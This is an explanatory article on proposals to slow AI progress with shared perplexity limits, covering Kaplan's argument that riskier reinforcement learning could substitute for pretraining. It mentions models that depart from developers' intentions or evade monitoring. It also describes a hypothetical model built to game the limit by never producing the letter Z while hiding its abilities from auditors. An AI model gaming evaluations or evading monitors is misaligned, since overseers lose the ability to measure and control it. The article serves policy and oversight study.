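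Chinese companies could still ignore an American law. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Both accept that a slowdown could help a less careful rival, but they disagree about how much of that danger diplomacy can remove.

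### A shared limit on perplexity

Companies that agree to slow down together need something to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it typically gives the actual next piece a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and at 1/4, it is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

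Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The wager is that the extra time will matter a great deal if capabilities are advancing faster than oversight. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because better algorithms let companies train stronger models with less computation. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

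Kaplan's reply on December 4 contains a counter-wager. A company that reached the limit on pretraining could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely than pretraining to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions, so the limit could make AI less safe.

His figures show that the substitution is possible. They combine OpenAI's pretraining losses with Anthropic's own version of a general capability index.

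| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.

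The limit backfires only if the substitute is also more dangerous. Suppose a point of capability gained through reinforcement learning carries k times the risk of a point gained through pretraining, and the limit prevents N points of pretraining progress. The limit then raises total risk if companies make up more than N/k points with extra reinforcement learning. That threshold is half of the lost progress if k is 2, and 80% if k is 1.25.

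There is less evidence on k. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, mentions that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks that models practice on) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This shows that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not how much risk comes with each point of capability or whether careful developers could avoid most of it.

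Because Kaplan explains how the harm would happen, he can also propose ways to prevent it. He would track a model's general capability after all its training, so a company would gain nothing by shifting effort between stages. Companies could still reach the permitted level by the riskier route, so it helps that he would also test directly whether models can evade monitoring. He would measure how much AI is speeding up AI research as well. He and Pachocki are closer than a dispute over a speed limit might suggest, since Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal and had asked for "other measurements" from the start.

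Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives the letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test passage makes its perplexity infinite, and the model would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and train a suspicious model further to check for hidden abilities. Kaplan similarly wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

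The limit could also raise risk by letting unused discoveries build up. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the time while the limit holds finding better ways to train models. Progress could then be very fast once somebody stole these discoveries or the limit ended. To address this, Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They point out that even without this restriction, the buildup does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now, and that regulators could lift the limit gradually.

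They conclude that the proposal would do good as it stands, although they prefer other ways to slow AI down. They published this two days before Kaplan's reply, and they mostly treat reinforcement learning as a gap that makes the limit less effective. But the limit could do harm if reinforcement learning is a more dangerous substitute. Their conclusion therefore depends on k being fairly low or on companies failing to recover much of the lost progress.

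Researchers are starting to develop ways to measure the danger. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common in a model. If a few kinds of training task caused most of the bad behavior, companies could repair or drop those tasks and keep the limit on pretraining.
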